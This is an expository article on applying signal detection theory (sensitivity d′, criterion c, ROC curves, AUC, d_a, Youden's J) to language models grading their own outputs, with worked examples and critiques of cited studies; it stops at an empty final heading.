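# Separating discrimination from response bias when language models grade their own outputs

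## What an approval rate hides: sensitivity and criterion

In self-evaluation, a language model judges its own output, such as an answer to a quiz question or a piece of code. A model can check thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a handful, and developers use the verdicts to decide which answers to keep and what score to report. A model asked whether its own answer is right often says yes. It may do so because it can tell right answers from wrong ones, or because it says yes to most things. Psychologists call the ability "discrimination" and the habit "response bias", and since the 1950s they have used signal detection theory to measure each separately.

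A model that approves 90% of its own answers may be approving exactly the right ones, or it may be unable to tell right from wrong and approve 90% of whatever it reads. Knowing how many answers are right isn't enough to determine how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones. If 75% are right, a judge that approves all of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones approves 90% overall, and so does a judge that approves 90% of each.

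Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) report a very similar real case in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They had Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answer about 7,200 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones, for an overall approval rate of about 91%. The model therefore separated right from wrong answers to some degree but still approved about two thirds of its errors, and neither fact can be inferred from the overall approval rate alone.

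### Four outcomes

Each trial has an output, its true quality and the judge's verdict. The true quality must come from a source other than the judge, such as an answer key, software tests or a careful human. Quality and verdict combine to give four possible outcomes.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | hit | miss |
| Bad output | false alarm | correct rejection |

When a judge approves a bad output, the error is called a "false alarm", which is an odd name for a failure to object. The term comes from tasks where "yes" meant that a signal was present, but here "yes" means that the output is good.

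The hit rate H is the share of good outputs that the judge approves, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of bad outputs that it approves. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F describe the judge's verdicts completely. The approval rate blends them in proportions that depend on the base rate, the share of outputs that are in fact good:

approval rate = base rate × H + (1 − base rate) × F

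*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to show why the share of answers a model marks "correct" is a poor estimate of accuracy. In its extreme case, the judge approves every answer, so the estimate is 100% whatever the true accuracy.

Measuring H and F requires both correct and incorrect outputs. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw that one" to all of them. The score is perfect, but someone with total amnesia who said yes to every face would get the same score, so the test also needs new faces. A study of self-evaluation can make the opposite mistake by asking a model only about its errors. Such a study measures only F, and a model can have a high F and still discriminate quite well, as Gemma does with an F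 of 68%.

### Two curves and a threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of radar. An operator watching a noisy screen has to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft, and an operator who reports every blip will never miss an aircraft. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. Tanner and the psychologist John Swets published on yes/no judgments in 1954. In 1966 David Green and Swets published *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which became the standard book (psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli).

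The same problem arose in medicine. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a 1949 address to American radiologists about colleagues who classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement was a disturbing mystery until it turned out to be partly due to response bias, with some radiologists more willing than others to say yes.

The theory supposes that each output gives the judge some amount of evidence, of whatever kind, that the output is good. Good outputs yield more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, and a fluent wrong answer may well yield more than a clumsy right one. The amounts form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for bad outputs to the left. The judge approves any output whose evidence exceeds a threshold, so H is the share of the area under the good curve that lies to the right of the threshold, and F is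 the same share for the bad curve. Moving the threshold raises or lowers H and F together. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

To get from H and F back to the curves, we use the function z, which any spreadsheet can compute. z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about −0.99.

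Now let the evidence for bad outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let the evidence for good outputs have mean d′ and the same standard deviation, and put the threshold at t. A share F of the bad outputs lies above t, which gives z(F) = −t. A share H of the good outputs lies above t, which gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting gets rid of t:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is sensitivity ("d-prime"), the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. At zero the judge cannot tell good from bad at all.

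The other measure, the criterion c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The midpoint lies at d′/2, so c = t − d′/2, which in terms of the two rates is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the threshold lies to the left of the midpoint and the judge is lenient. A positive c means that the judge is strict. At c = 0 the judge rejects good outputs exactly as often as it approves bad ones. (Threshold and criterion are not quite the same thing: if d′ grows while t stays put, c changes anyway.)

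### Three graders

Take 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones, and give all 200 to three graders.

| Grader | Good outputs approved | Bad outputs approved | Approval rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 67% | 67% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| B | 50 | 16 | 33% | 67% | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| C | 93 | 69 | 81% | 62% | 0.98 | −0.99 |

For grader A, d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.50) = 0.99 and c = −[z(0.84) + z(0.50)]/2 = −0.50. Grader B has the same d′, but its c is +0.50. Both grade 134 of the 200 outputs correctly, so they have the same accuracy, though A approves about twice as many outputs as B. Which one to prefer depends on which kind of mistake is worse. A approves 50 bad outputs and rejects 16 good ones, while B approves 16 bad outputs and rejects 50 good ones.

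Grader C is no better than A or B at telling good outputs from bad. It approves more of both, so someone who looked only at the good outputs would call it the best of the three. The gap in sensitivity between 0.98 and 0.99 comes from rounding to whole outputs. In the picture, all three graders have the same pair of curves, and their thresholds are about 0.99 for B, 0 for A and −0.50 for C.

C also shows that accuracy can fall while discrimination stays the same. Wixted gives a starker example, in which one participant with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 scores 84% and another with H = 0.98 and F = 0.50 scores 74%, although d′ is about 2.0 for both.

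Pairs like A and B exist among real models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, looked at a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call an external tool, such as a search function. Calling the tool counts as a "yes". Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, told the cases apart about equally well, with balanced accuracies (the average of H and 1 − F) of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

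Problems with sensitivity and criterion need different repairs. A judge with a low d′ needs better evidence, which may mean a better model. If a judge has a decent d′ but a badly placed threshold, moving the threshold may be enough. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) compares two models answering trivia questions. The one that discriminated better also had the more lenient criterion, and Cacioli concludes that it needs an adjusted criterion rather than more capability. Stanislaw and Todorov give an older example from factories, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in response bias, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see faults.

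### What a pure shift toward approval looks like

If H and F rise together and d′ does not change, the judge has only shifted toward approval. If H rises and F stays the same or falls, discrimination has improved. In mixed cases, both rates rise and d′ also changes.

The comparison has to use z values, because percentage points mislead. From grader A to grader C, approvals rise by 0.48 z units for good outputs and 0.50 for bad ones, so C is more lenient than A but about as good at telling good outputs from bad. In percentage points the rises are 9 and 19, which makes C look like a worse judge. Percentage points can also hide an improvement. If A had gone from 84 and 50 to 94 and 60, the equal 10-point rises would look like pure leniency, but d′ would have risen from 0.99 to 1.30. Subtracting F from H, a common shortcut, therefore doesn't remove response bias.

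A claim that d′ does not change also rests on an estimate. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the standard error of grader A's d′ is about 0.2, so the data are compatible with values from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. A small experiment that finds no change in d′ therefore doesn't rule out a useful improvement or a serious decline.

The same ambiguity arises whenever a model gives a yes/no response. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply these formulas to refusals. Counting refusals of dangerous requests can't show why a model refuses more of them after a change to its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). The model may recognise danger better, or it may now refuse more of everything, including harmless requests.

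### Signs and names that vary

Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check the conventions first, since the same symbols can mean opposite things.

The most common source of trouble is what counts as "yes". Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study models that check another model's recommendations, and count the rejection of a flawed recommendation as a hit. Their H is therefore the correct-rejection rate in the table of outcomes above, and their F is the miss rate. The swap does not change d′, because z(1 − F) − z(1 − H) equals z(H) − z(F), but it flips the sign of c. A negative c in their paper means that the overseer is quick to reject. Similarly, a low c in Gupta and Tanwisuth's work means that the model is quick to refuse.

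Papers also differ in how they describe the sign of c. Kumaran and colleagues report d′ = 1.67 and c = −1.34 for Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers (the rounded percentages give slightly smaller values), and they call the criterion "strongly conservative". But they code approval as "yes", and Gemma approved two thirds of its errors, so it is a very lenient judge. They note its strong bias toward yes themselves. Cacioli calls negative values "liberal", the usual term in psychology. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, in which case negative values mean a strict criterion.

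The formula for d′ also varies. A teaching page from Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* measures z from the upper end of the bell curve, which reverses the sign of every z-score, so it writes d′ = z(F) − z(H). The result is the same, but using that formula with an ordinary spreadsheet function, which measures z from the lower end, would give a good judge a negative d′, as if it performed worse than chance.

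"Sensitivity" is the most misleading of these terms. In medicine and much of machine learning it means the hit rate, and Lee and colleagues use it that way. A judge that approves everything has perfect sensitivity in this sense but a d′ of zero.

### Extreme rates and unequal curves

A judge that approves every good output has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov call loglinear, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of good and bad outputs before computing the rates. For a judge that approves all of 100 good and 100 bad outputs, both rates become 100.5/101, and the formulas give d′ = 0 and c = −2.58, which correctly describes a judge with no discrimination and a strong bias toward approval.

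The correction can produce a misleading d′ when good outputs far outnumber bad ones, as they will for any model that is usually right. Suppose the judge that approves everything grades 90 good outputs and 10 bad ones. The corrected rates are 90.5/91 and 10.5/11, which give a d′ of 0.85 even though the judge does not discriminate at all. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers set d′ to zero when both rates are 1, but a judge that approves nearly everything can get a similarly misleading d′ without meeting that condition. The safest course is to collect more bad outputs.

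The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, and a single pair of H and F isn't enough to detect this. Cacioli used the probability that a language model assigned to its own answer as the evidence, and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions tested, with the evidence for correct answers more spread out. Checking the assumption requires an ROC curve, which plots several pairs of H and F from the same judge at different thresholds.

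## Drawing an ROC curve from a language model's verdicts

A judge that answers only yes or no has one hit rate (H) and one false-alarm rate (F). These give a single point on a graph with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, and many different curves pass through that point. To draw the judge's own curve, a researcher needs a score for each output. The researcher, rather than the model, can then set the threshold and try several values.

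### A curve from five ratings

Suppose a judge rates 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones from 1 ("surely wrong") to 5 ("surely right").

| Rating | Good outputs | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 25 | 11 |
| 3 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 1 | 7 | 31 |

The strictest rule approves only the 5s, which gives H = 0.25 and F = 0.05. The next rule also approves the 4s, which adds 25 good outputs and 11 bad ones. Each further step down the scale adds another row of the table.

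| Rule | H | F | d′ | c | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 5 only | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.97 | +1.16 | 0.20 |
| Approve 4 and up | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.99 | +0.50 | 0.34 |
| Approve 3 and up | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 0.34 |
| Approve 2 and up | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 0.24 |

The last three rows are graders B, A and C from the previous section, which could have been one judge with three thresholds. Adding the corner where the judge approves nothing (0, 0) and the corner where it approves everything (1, 1) gives six points, and joining them completes the curve. The curve for a judge that couldn't discriminate at all would be a straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

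The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random good output has a higher rating than a random bad one, with a tie counting as half. Each of the 25 good outputs rated 5 outranks 95 bad outputs and ties with the other 5, so it scores 97.5 points. Each good output rated 4 scores 89.5, each 3 scores 67, each 2 scores 40.5 and each 1 scores 15.5. The total is 7,426 points across 10,000 pairs of good and bad outputs, so the AUC is 0.74.

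Two bell curves with a d′ of 0.99 would give an AUC of 0.76. The difference arises because straight lines between the points miss some of the area under the curve, and they miss more when there are fewer points. A yes/no verdict gives only one point between the corners, so the AUC is (1 + H − F)/2. That is 0.67 for grader A and 0.62 for grader C, although the two have the same underlying curve. An AUC computed from binary verdicts therefore still depends on the threshold, even though AUC is supposed to avoid that dependence.

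### Where the scores come from

Ratings are the easiest scores to get, since any model that writes text can supply them, but models use rating scales badly. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer knowledge and maths questions and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100, so even the strictest cut accepts all of those answers, and the lower-left part of its curve is missing.

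Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% of all answers, so its most common rating carried almost no information about correctness. Even if the remaining ratings separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, these figures would cap the AUC at about 0.57, but the paper reports 0.79.

Dai and Wang also varied the confidence scale and found that 0–20 worked best and 0–5 worst. For GPT-5.2, their sensitivity measure was 1.92 on the 0–20 scale, 1.84 on 0–100 and 1.68 on 0–5. But they computed it from a single cut near the top of each scale. At a cut of 90%, only a 5 counts as high confidence on the 0–5 scale, while both 19 and 20 count on the 0–20 scale. The strictness of the cut therefore changed with the scale, so full ROC curves would be a fairer comparison.

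A finer score is available when the model's developer exposes the probabilities behind each word. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had models judge their own answers to maths problems and computed

p(YES) = probability of Yes ÷ (probability of Yes + probability of No)

at the place where the verdict goes. Models can spell a verdict in several ways, so the calculation has to add them up. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which uses True and False, includes capitalised forms and forms with a leading space. The log-odds, ln[p(YES)/(1 − p(YES))], put the outputs in the same order and spread out values that crowd against 0 or 1. A model that simply picks the likelier word is cutting the log-odds at zero. Cutting them anywhere else gives the rest of the curve.

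This works only if the model is sometimes unsure. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes judges for which it failed. The researchers recorded the 100 most likely words at each verdict, and for one model, Gemma, the losing word was missing from the list in 84–99% of verdicts. In a sample of verdicts for which they looked up the exact probabilities, the losing word's median probability was one in ten billion. They stopped trying to choose a threshold for that model and used its plain verdicts.

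Judges that reason in writing before they answer tend to have the same problem, presumably because the verdict only repeats the reasoning's conclusion. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging over a judge's possible verdicts worked better than taking the most likely one, but that written reasoning could collapse the spread of probability across verdicts.

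For such judges, the remaining option is to run the judgment several times and use the share of runs that approve as the score. Ten runs give eleven possible scores but take ten times the compute. The scores are rough, with a standard error of 16 percentage points when the true approval rate for an output is 50%. If the model would answer No only once in ten billion runs, all ten runs will almost certainly approve, and the score will be no more informative than a single verdict.

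### Why several prompts do not make one curve

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ask each judge for a graded score and apply thresholds to it themselves. They reject the alternative of telling the judge to be strict, then neutral, then lenient, and joining the three resulting points.

Changing the threshold on a fixed set of scores does not change the scores themselves, so every output that passes a strict threshold also passes a lenient one. Changing the prompt makes the model evaluate the outputs again with different input, and it may rank them differently. If the strict prompt approves an output that the lenient prompt rejects, and repeated runs confirm this, a threshold shift alone cannot explain the difference. Each prompt has its own ROC curve, and a curve drawn through one point from each does not describe any single judge.

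Suppose a neutral prompt gives H = 0.84 and F = 0.50, and a strict one gives H = 0.42 and F = 0.16. The two points look like part of an ordinary ROC curve when joined. But d′ is 0.99 at the first point and 0.79 at the second, so if the evidence distributions are equally wide, the strict prompt has also made the judge worse at discriminating. Cacioli reports a similar result, in which a strict prompt lowered sensitivity and hardly moved the criterion. Comparing prompts properly requires drawing a whole curve for each.

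Comparing judges at their default thresholds is also unreliable, because each judge is then an arbitrary point on its own curve. Chen and colleagues prove that the judge with the better score at default thresholds can be worse at every matched setting. Their judges decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Their curve differs slightly from an ROC curve in that it plots how often a verdict stays the same after a harmless edit against how often it changes after an edit that alters the correct verdict. They compared seven judges at thresholds where at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged, and found that the judges changed their verdicts after only 32% of the edits that altered the correct one.

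A drawback of thresholding a judge's ratings is that the curve depends on the rating scale. A judge that uses only a few distinct ratings produces a curve with few points. If a judge doesn't give graded ratings, only a single point is reported.

### The z-ROC and unequal curves

With several points from one judge, it becomes possible to test the assumption that the evidence for good and bad outputs forms two equally wide bell curves. Keep the bad curve from the previous section (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and let the good one have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a threshold t, z(F) is still −t, but z(H) is now (μ − t)/σ. Putting the first into the second gives

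z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

A plot of z(H) against z(F), called the z-ROC, should be a straight line if the evidence is normally distributed. Its slope is the width of the curve for bad outputs divided by the width of the curve for good outputs. The four points in the worked example lie on a line with slope 1.00, so the widths are equal. A slope below 1 means that the evidence for good outputs is more spread out. A bend means that at least one of the curves isn't a bell curve.

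If the slope isn't 1, d′ depends on the threshold. Take a judge with μ = 1.5 and a slope of 0.6:

| Threshold t | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict) | 0.62 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| −1 (lenient) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

Only the threshold has changed here, but d′ has fallen by more than half. This matters for self-evaluation because models tend to approve most of their own answers. If the slope is below 1, d′ understates how well a lenient judge discriminates.

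The usual remedy is d_a, which Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, write in a form that here reduces to

d_a = √2 × μ / √(σ² + 1)

d_a is the distance between the means divided by an average of the two widths. For the judge in the table it is 1.09 at every threshold, and when the widths are equal it equals d′. It can be calculated by multiplying the intercept of the z-ROC by √[2/(1 + s²)], where s is the slope. (Cacioli also defines s as the slope, but prints a formula that is correct only if s is the inverse of the slope.) If both curves are normal, the AUC is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of d_a/√2, which is 0.78 here.

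### What temperature did in Cacioli's experiment

Cacioli's study of trivia answers is the fullest attempt so far to fit these curves to language models. It covers two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions. Each model answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures (the setting that controls how random its choice of words is), for 168,000 trials in all.

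Cacioli scored each answer by the average log-probability per token that the model gave it, rather than asking the model for a verdict. He sorted these scores into 20 bins, used each boundary between bins as a threshold to draw the ROC curve, and fitted bell curves of unequal width. The z-ROC slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with a typical slope of about 0.8 in studies of human memory.

The main question was whether temperature moves only the criterion, as payoffs do in experiments with people. Someone who earns more for each hit says yes more often without telling signal from noise any better. Temperature moved the criterion but also changed the AUC, contrary to Cacioli's preregistered prediction. The AUC rose with temperature for all three models on both sets of questions, by 0.07 to 0.15, while the study had counted at most 0.016 as "no change". For the base model on one set,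 going from the lowest temperature to the highest raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.86, moved c from −2.51 to −1.43, and lowered accuracy from 59% to 34%.

The comparison with payoffs fails because temperature changes the answer the model writes, while a payoff leaves the stimulus unchanged, so each temperature has its own set of outputs. Cacioli attributes the higher AUC to a wider spread of log-probabilities, not to better knowledge. The AUC may also be higher because a very random model makes many errors to which it assigns low probability, and these are easy to spot.

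Changing the judge's temperature is not a substitute for varying the threshold, whether the judge gives the likelier verdict or samples one. If the outputs being graded stay the same and each verdict is a single word, temperature only divides the log-odds by a constant. This changes neither the order of the outputs nor the sign of their log-odds, so the ROC curve and the likelier verdicts stay the same. Sampled verdicts get noisier as the temperature rises, which pulls both H and F towards 50%.

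Cacioli's fitted values need some care. The conclusion that Mistral discriminated better than Llama-Instruct and needed only a different criterion rests on d_a, which was 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama-Instruct. The AUCs put them the other way round, at 0.71 and 0.77. Mistral's scores left many bins nearly empty, and with equally full bins its d_a fell to about 1.5. For the base model, the slope and the fitted ratio of widths even disagree about which curve is wider. Cacioli takes such gaps as a sign that the evidence isn't quite normal, in which case the AUC is the safer measure. (The answer key also rejected about 30% of correct answers in a human check, which lowers every estimate of sensitivity.)

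Cacioli compared the probabilities a model assigned to correct answers with those it assigned to its own errors, holding the wording of each fixed, and found a d_a of about zero in most conditions. Against wrong answers picked at random, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. A model produces an error because it assigns that error a high probability, so answer probability is poor evidence for telling its own errors from correct answers. A model asked "Is this answer right?" may well use other information, so the ROC curve for its grading has to be drawn from its verdicts rather than from answer probabilities.

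### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Many studies have only yes/no verdicts and need one number to summarize them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's J, which is H − F, or equivalently balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2. Their argument starts from developers' use of judges to compare models. By the approval-rate formula from the previous section, if two models' true shares of good outputs differ by Δx, their approval rates differ by J × Δx. Grader A, with a J of 0.34, would shrink a true gap of 10 points to 3.4, and Grader C would shrink it to 2.4.

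J also doesn't depend on the base rate, unlike accuracy or the F1 score, a common measure that ignores correct rejections. In one of their cases, two judges looked for safety violations among 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless responses. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, mostly because harmless responses are common. The first scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75, and on d′.

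All this holds for a judge whose threshold will not change. As a measure of discrimination, J is still affected by response bias, which is why graders A and C get J values of 0.34 and 0.24 despite having the same d′. On their shared ROC curve, J rises from 0 at either end to 0.38 in the middle. J would be independent of the threshold only if ROC curves were straight lines with a slope of 1, and they rarely are.

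In another of the paper's cases, two judges check whether responses follow a required format, and 200 of the 1,000 responses belong to the class they should flag. Judge A flags 25% of these and 2.5% of the others. Judge B flags 20% and none of the others. J is higher for A, at 0.225 against 0.20, but with the usual correction for a rate of zero, d′ is about 1.3 for A and 2.4 for B. The correction strongly affects B's figure, but even if B's true false-alarm rate were 0.4%, roughly the highest rate consistent with zero errors in 800, its d′ would be about 1.8. B looks like the better detector, but its threshold is very strict. If that threshold can be changed, B is probably the better choice, though a single ROC point can't confirm that the two evidence curves are equally wide.

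Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, in which balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy. They drew each judge's H and F independently at random, so the simulation contains no judges that share a curve and differ only in threshold. The results support using J to choose among fixed judges but don't bear on discrimination. If a judge gives scores, they advise using separate data to set the threshold where J is highest.

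AUC avoids the choice of a threshold by averaging over all thresholds, but this can also be a drawback. Gulati and Wunder consider a developer who sends the lowest-scoring answers to a human reviewer. They prove that, for a given base rate, AUC depends only on the share of errors caught, averaged over every review budget from 0 to 100%, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. In one of their comparisons, the AUCs of the judge's p(YES) and a score based on the model's internal activity weren't clearly different, but with a budget of 5%, the internal-activity score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

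### The belief-bias dispute

Psychologists have already argued at length about whether an apparent loss of discrimination was only a shift of threshold. In the experiments, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and they tend to accept conclusions they already believe. Trippas and colleagues give the example that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. Many people accept this argument, although it is invalid. Experiments since the 1980s also found a smaller gap in acceptance rates between valid and invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. Most theorists took this to mean that people reason less well about conclusions they believe.

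*When more data steer us wrong* (Rotello, Heit and Dubé, 2014) gives typical figures from an experiment the three psychologists published in 2010 (d′ is added here).

| Conclusion | Valid accepted (H) | Invalid accepted (F) | H − F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Unbelievable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

H − F shows people discriminating much better when the conclusion is unbelievable, and d′ shows a smaller gap. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit also collected confidence ratings and drew the ROCs. These were curved and asymmetric, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve. A z-ROC with a slope of 0.82 passes through both rows of the table and gives a single d_a of 0.93. A line can be drawn through any two points, so the argument depended on the ratings. They concluded that believability had only moved the threshold,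 and that theorists had spent three decades trying to explain an effect that didn't exist. Rotello and colleagues point out that bigger samples would not have exposed the mistake, since they only make a spurious difference in H − F look more certain.

Klauer and Kellen disagreed in a 2011 reply. They reanalysed old and new data and argued that the ROC for plain "valid" or "invalid" responses is straight, so a curve from confidence ratings may not describe the yes/no judgments that most experiments had used. In their analysis, a model with straight ROCs fitted better, and belief bias involved more than response bias.

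The 2010 work did include a test that moved the threshold more directly. As Rotello and Heit (2014) describe in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, the experimenters told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another that 15% were. Both groups saw the same problems, half of which were valid. The two sides disagreed about what the data showed.

Later evidence mostly supports the threshold account. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) removed the threshold by showing people two arguments and asking which was valid, and found no belief bias in its first two experiments. (AUC measures the chance of picking the right one from such a pair.) Trippas and colleagues, including both Dubé and Kellen, then reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants. Believability had no general effect on discrimination, though it seemed to have an effect that varied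 with people's reasoning ability. Once their model allowed for differences between people and between problems, the curves were no longer systematically lopsided, so ordinary d′ would have been adequate.

Klauer and Kellen's objection also applies to language models. A model may use different evidence to rate an output than to give a yes-or-no verdict, especially since the two requests need different prompts. A simple check is to collect yes-or-no verdicts too and plot their hit and false-alarm rates as a point on the same graph. If the point lies well away from the rating curve, the curve doesn't describe the verdicts.

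### Extreme rates and repeated questions

Rates of 0 or 1 are more common on a curve than in a single verdict, because the strictest cut often approves no bad outputs and the most lenient one may approve every good output. These rates are no problem for the AUC, but a z-ROC needs the loglinear correction from the previous section. With 100 bad outputs, zero false alarms then give a z(F) of −2.58. That value depends more on the number of outputs than on the judge, and such an extreme point can tilt the whole line. Merging nearly empty rating levels, or fitting the two bell curves to the raw counts by maximum likelihood, is better.

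Studies usually estimate the uncertainty of an AUC or d_a with a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, recomputes the figure, and repeats this thousands of times. If a study has several answers to each question, it should draw whole questions and keep all their answers together. Chen and colleagues do the equivalent when they resample original items instead of edited versions. Answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of answers to different questions. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3 between them, a standard error that treats all answers as independent is too small by a factor of about 1.9. Judging each answer ten times doesn't increase the number of questions. When two judges have graded the same answers, each new sample should contain the same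 questions for both.

Pooling questions can also inflate the AUC. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A judge that recognises hard questions but never reads the answers could give every answer to an easy question a high score and every answer to a hard one a low score. Its AUC would be 0.90. This judge is useful for deciding which questions to pass to a human, but worthless for choosing the best of ten answers to one question. That weakness shows only when the AUC is computed within each question, where it is 0.50.

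## What a change in the criterion can mean

A judge whose c falls from 0 to −0.50 has become more lenient. The obvious explanation is that it now approves on weaker evidence, but c can also fall when the judge demands exactly as much evidence as before. Since c is measured from the midpoint between the two evidence curves, it changes if either the threshold or the curves move. With threshold t, mean evidence μ0 for bad outputs and μ1 for good ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both,

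c = t − ½(μ0 + μ1)

### Three ways to lower c

Take a judge whose threshold starts at the midpoint, and change one thing at a time.

| Change | μ0 | μ1 | t | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Threshold drops by 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| All outputs gain 0.5 of evidence | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.50 |
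| Only bad outputs gain 0.5 of evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Lowering the threshold produces the same H and F, and so the same d′ and c, as raising the evidence for every output by the same amount. As Michael Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* explains, two rates can determine only two quantities. The judge has three unknowns (t, μ0 and μ1), and adding the same amount to all three has no observable effect.

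Testing more outputs or plotting a full ROC curve doesn't distinguish a shift in the criterion from a uniform shift in the evidence. If a judge rates outputs from 1 to 5, lowering all four cut-offs between the ratings by 0.5 gives the same ratings as adding 0.5 to the evidence for every output.

If bad outputs alone gain evidence in their favor, d′ and c both fall. This could happen if a new version of a model wrote more fluent wrong answers. A researcher might then report that the judge had become less discerning and more lenient, when its threshold hadn't moved and the wrong answers had become more convincing.

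### The argument from illusions

Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They use the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outward than if they point inward. They simulated ten observers who judged 5 cm and 7 cm lines as "short" or "long". The tails made lines look about 13% longer or shorter, but the observers always answered "long" when a line looked longer than 6 cm. The tails changed c but not d′, even though they affected only how long the lines looked. When the researchers simulated a response bias instead, they got similar values of d′ and c.

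Their diagrams show a distortion of 0.8 cm, and the simulated perception had a random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. With these values, an observer who sees every line as 0.8 cm too long and uses the 6 cm cut-off calls 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones "long". An observer who sees the lines correctly but uses a cut-off of 5.2 cm produces the same percentages.

Real illusions behave in the same way. A single flash of light accompanied by two beeps can look like two flashes, and other experiments make a good case that people really see the second flash. Working from published accuracy figures, Witt and colleagues put d′ at about 0.83 with one beep and 0.73 with two. In the terms used here, c went from about +0.62 to −1.04. (Their formula omits the factor −½, so they give −1.24 and 2.08.)

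If a model approves more of its own outputs than of another model's, and the increase in z units is the same for good and bad outputs, it may be setting a lower threshold for outputs it recognises as its own. Or its own outputs may look better to it, perhaps because their phrasing and reasoning are familiar. Both explanations predict the same H and F.

A developer who only wants better verdicts may not need to know the cause, since a higher threshold for the model's own outputs corrects either problem. The cause matters more for other remedies. Hiding the author's name may help if the name lowers the threshold, but it won't help if the model rates the wording itself more highly.

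### Replies from psychology

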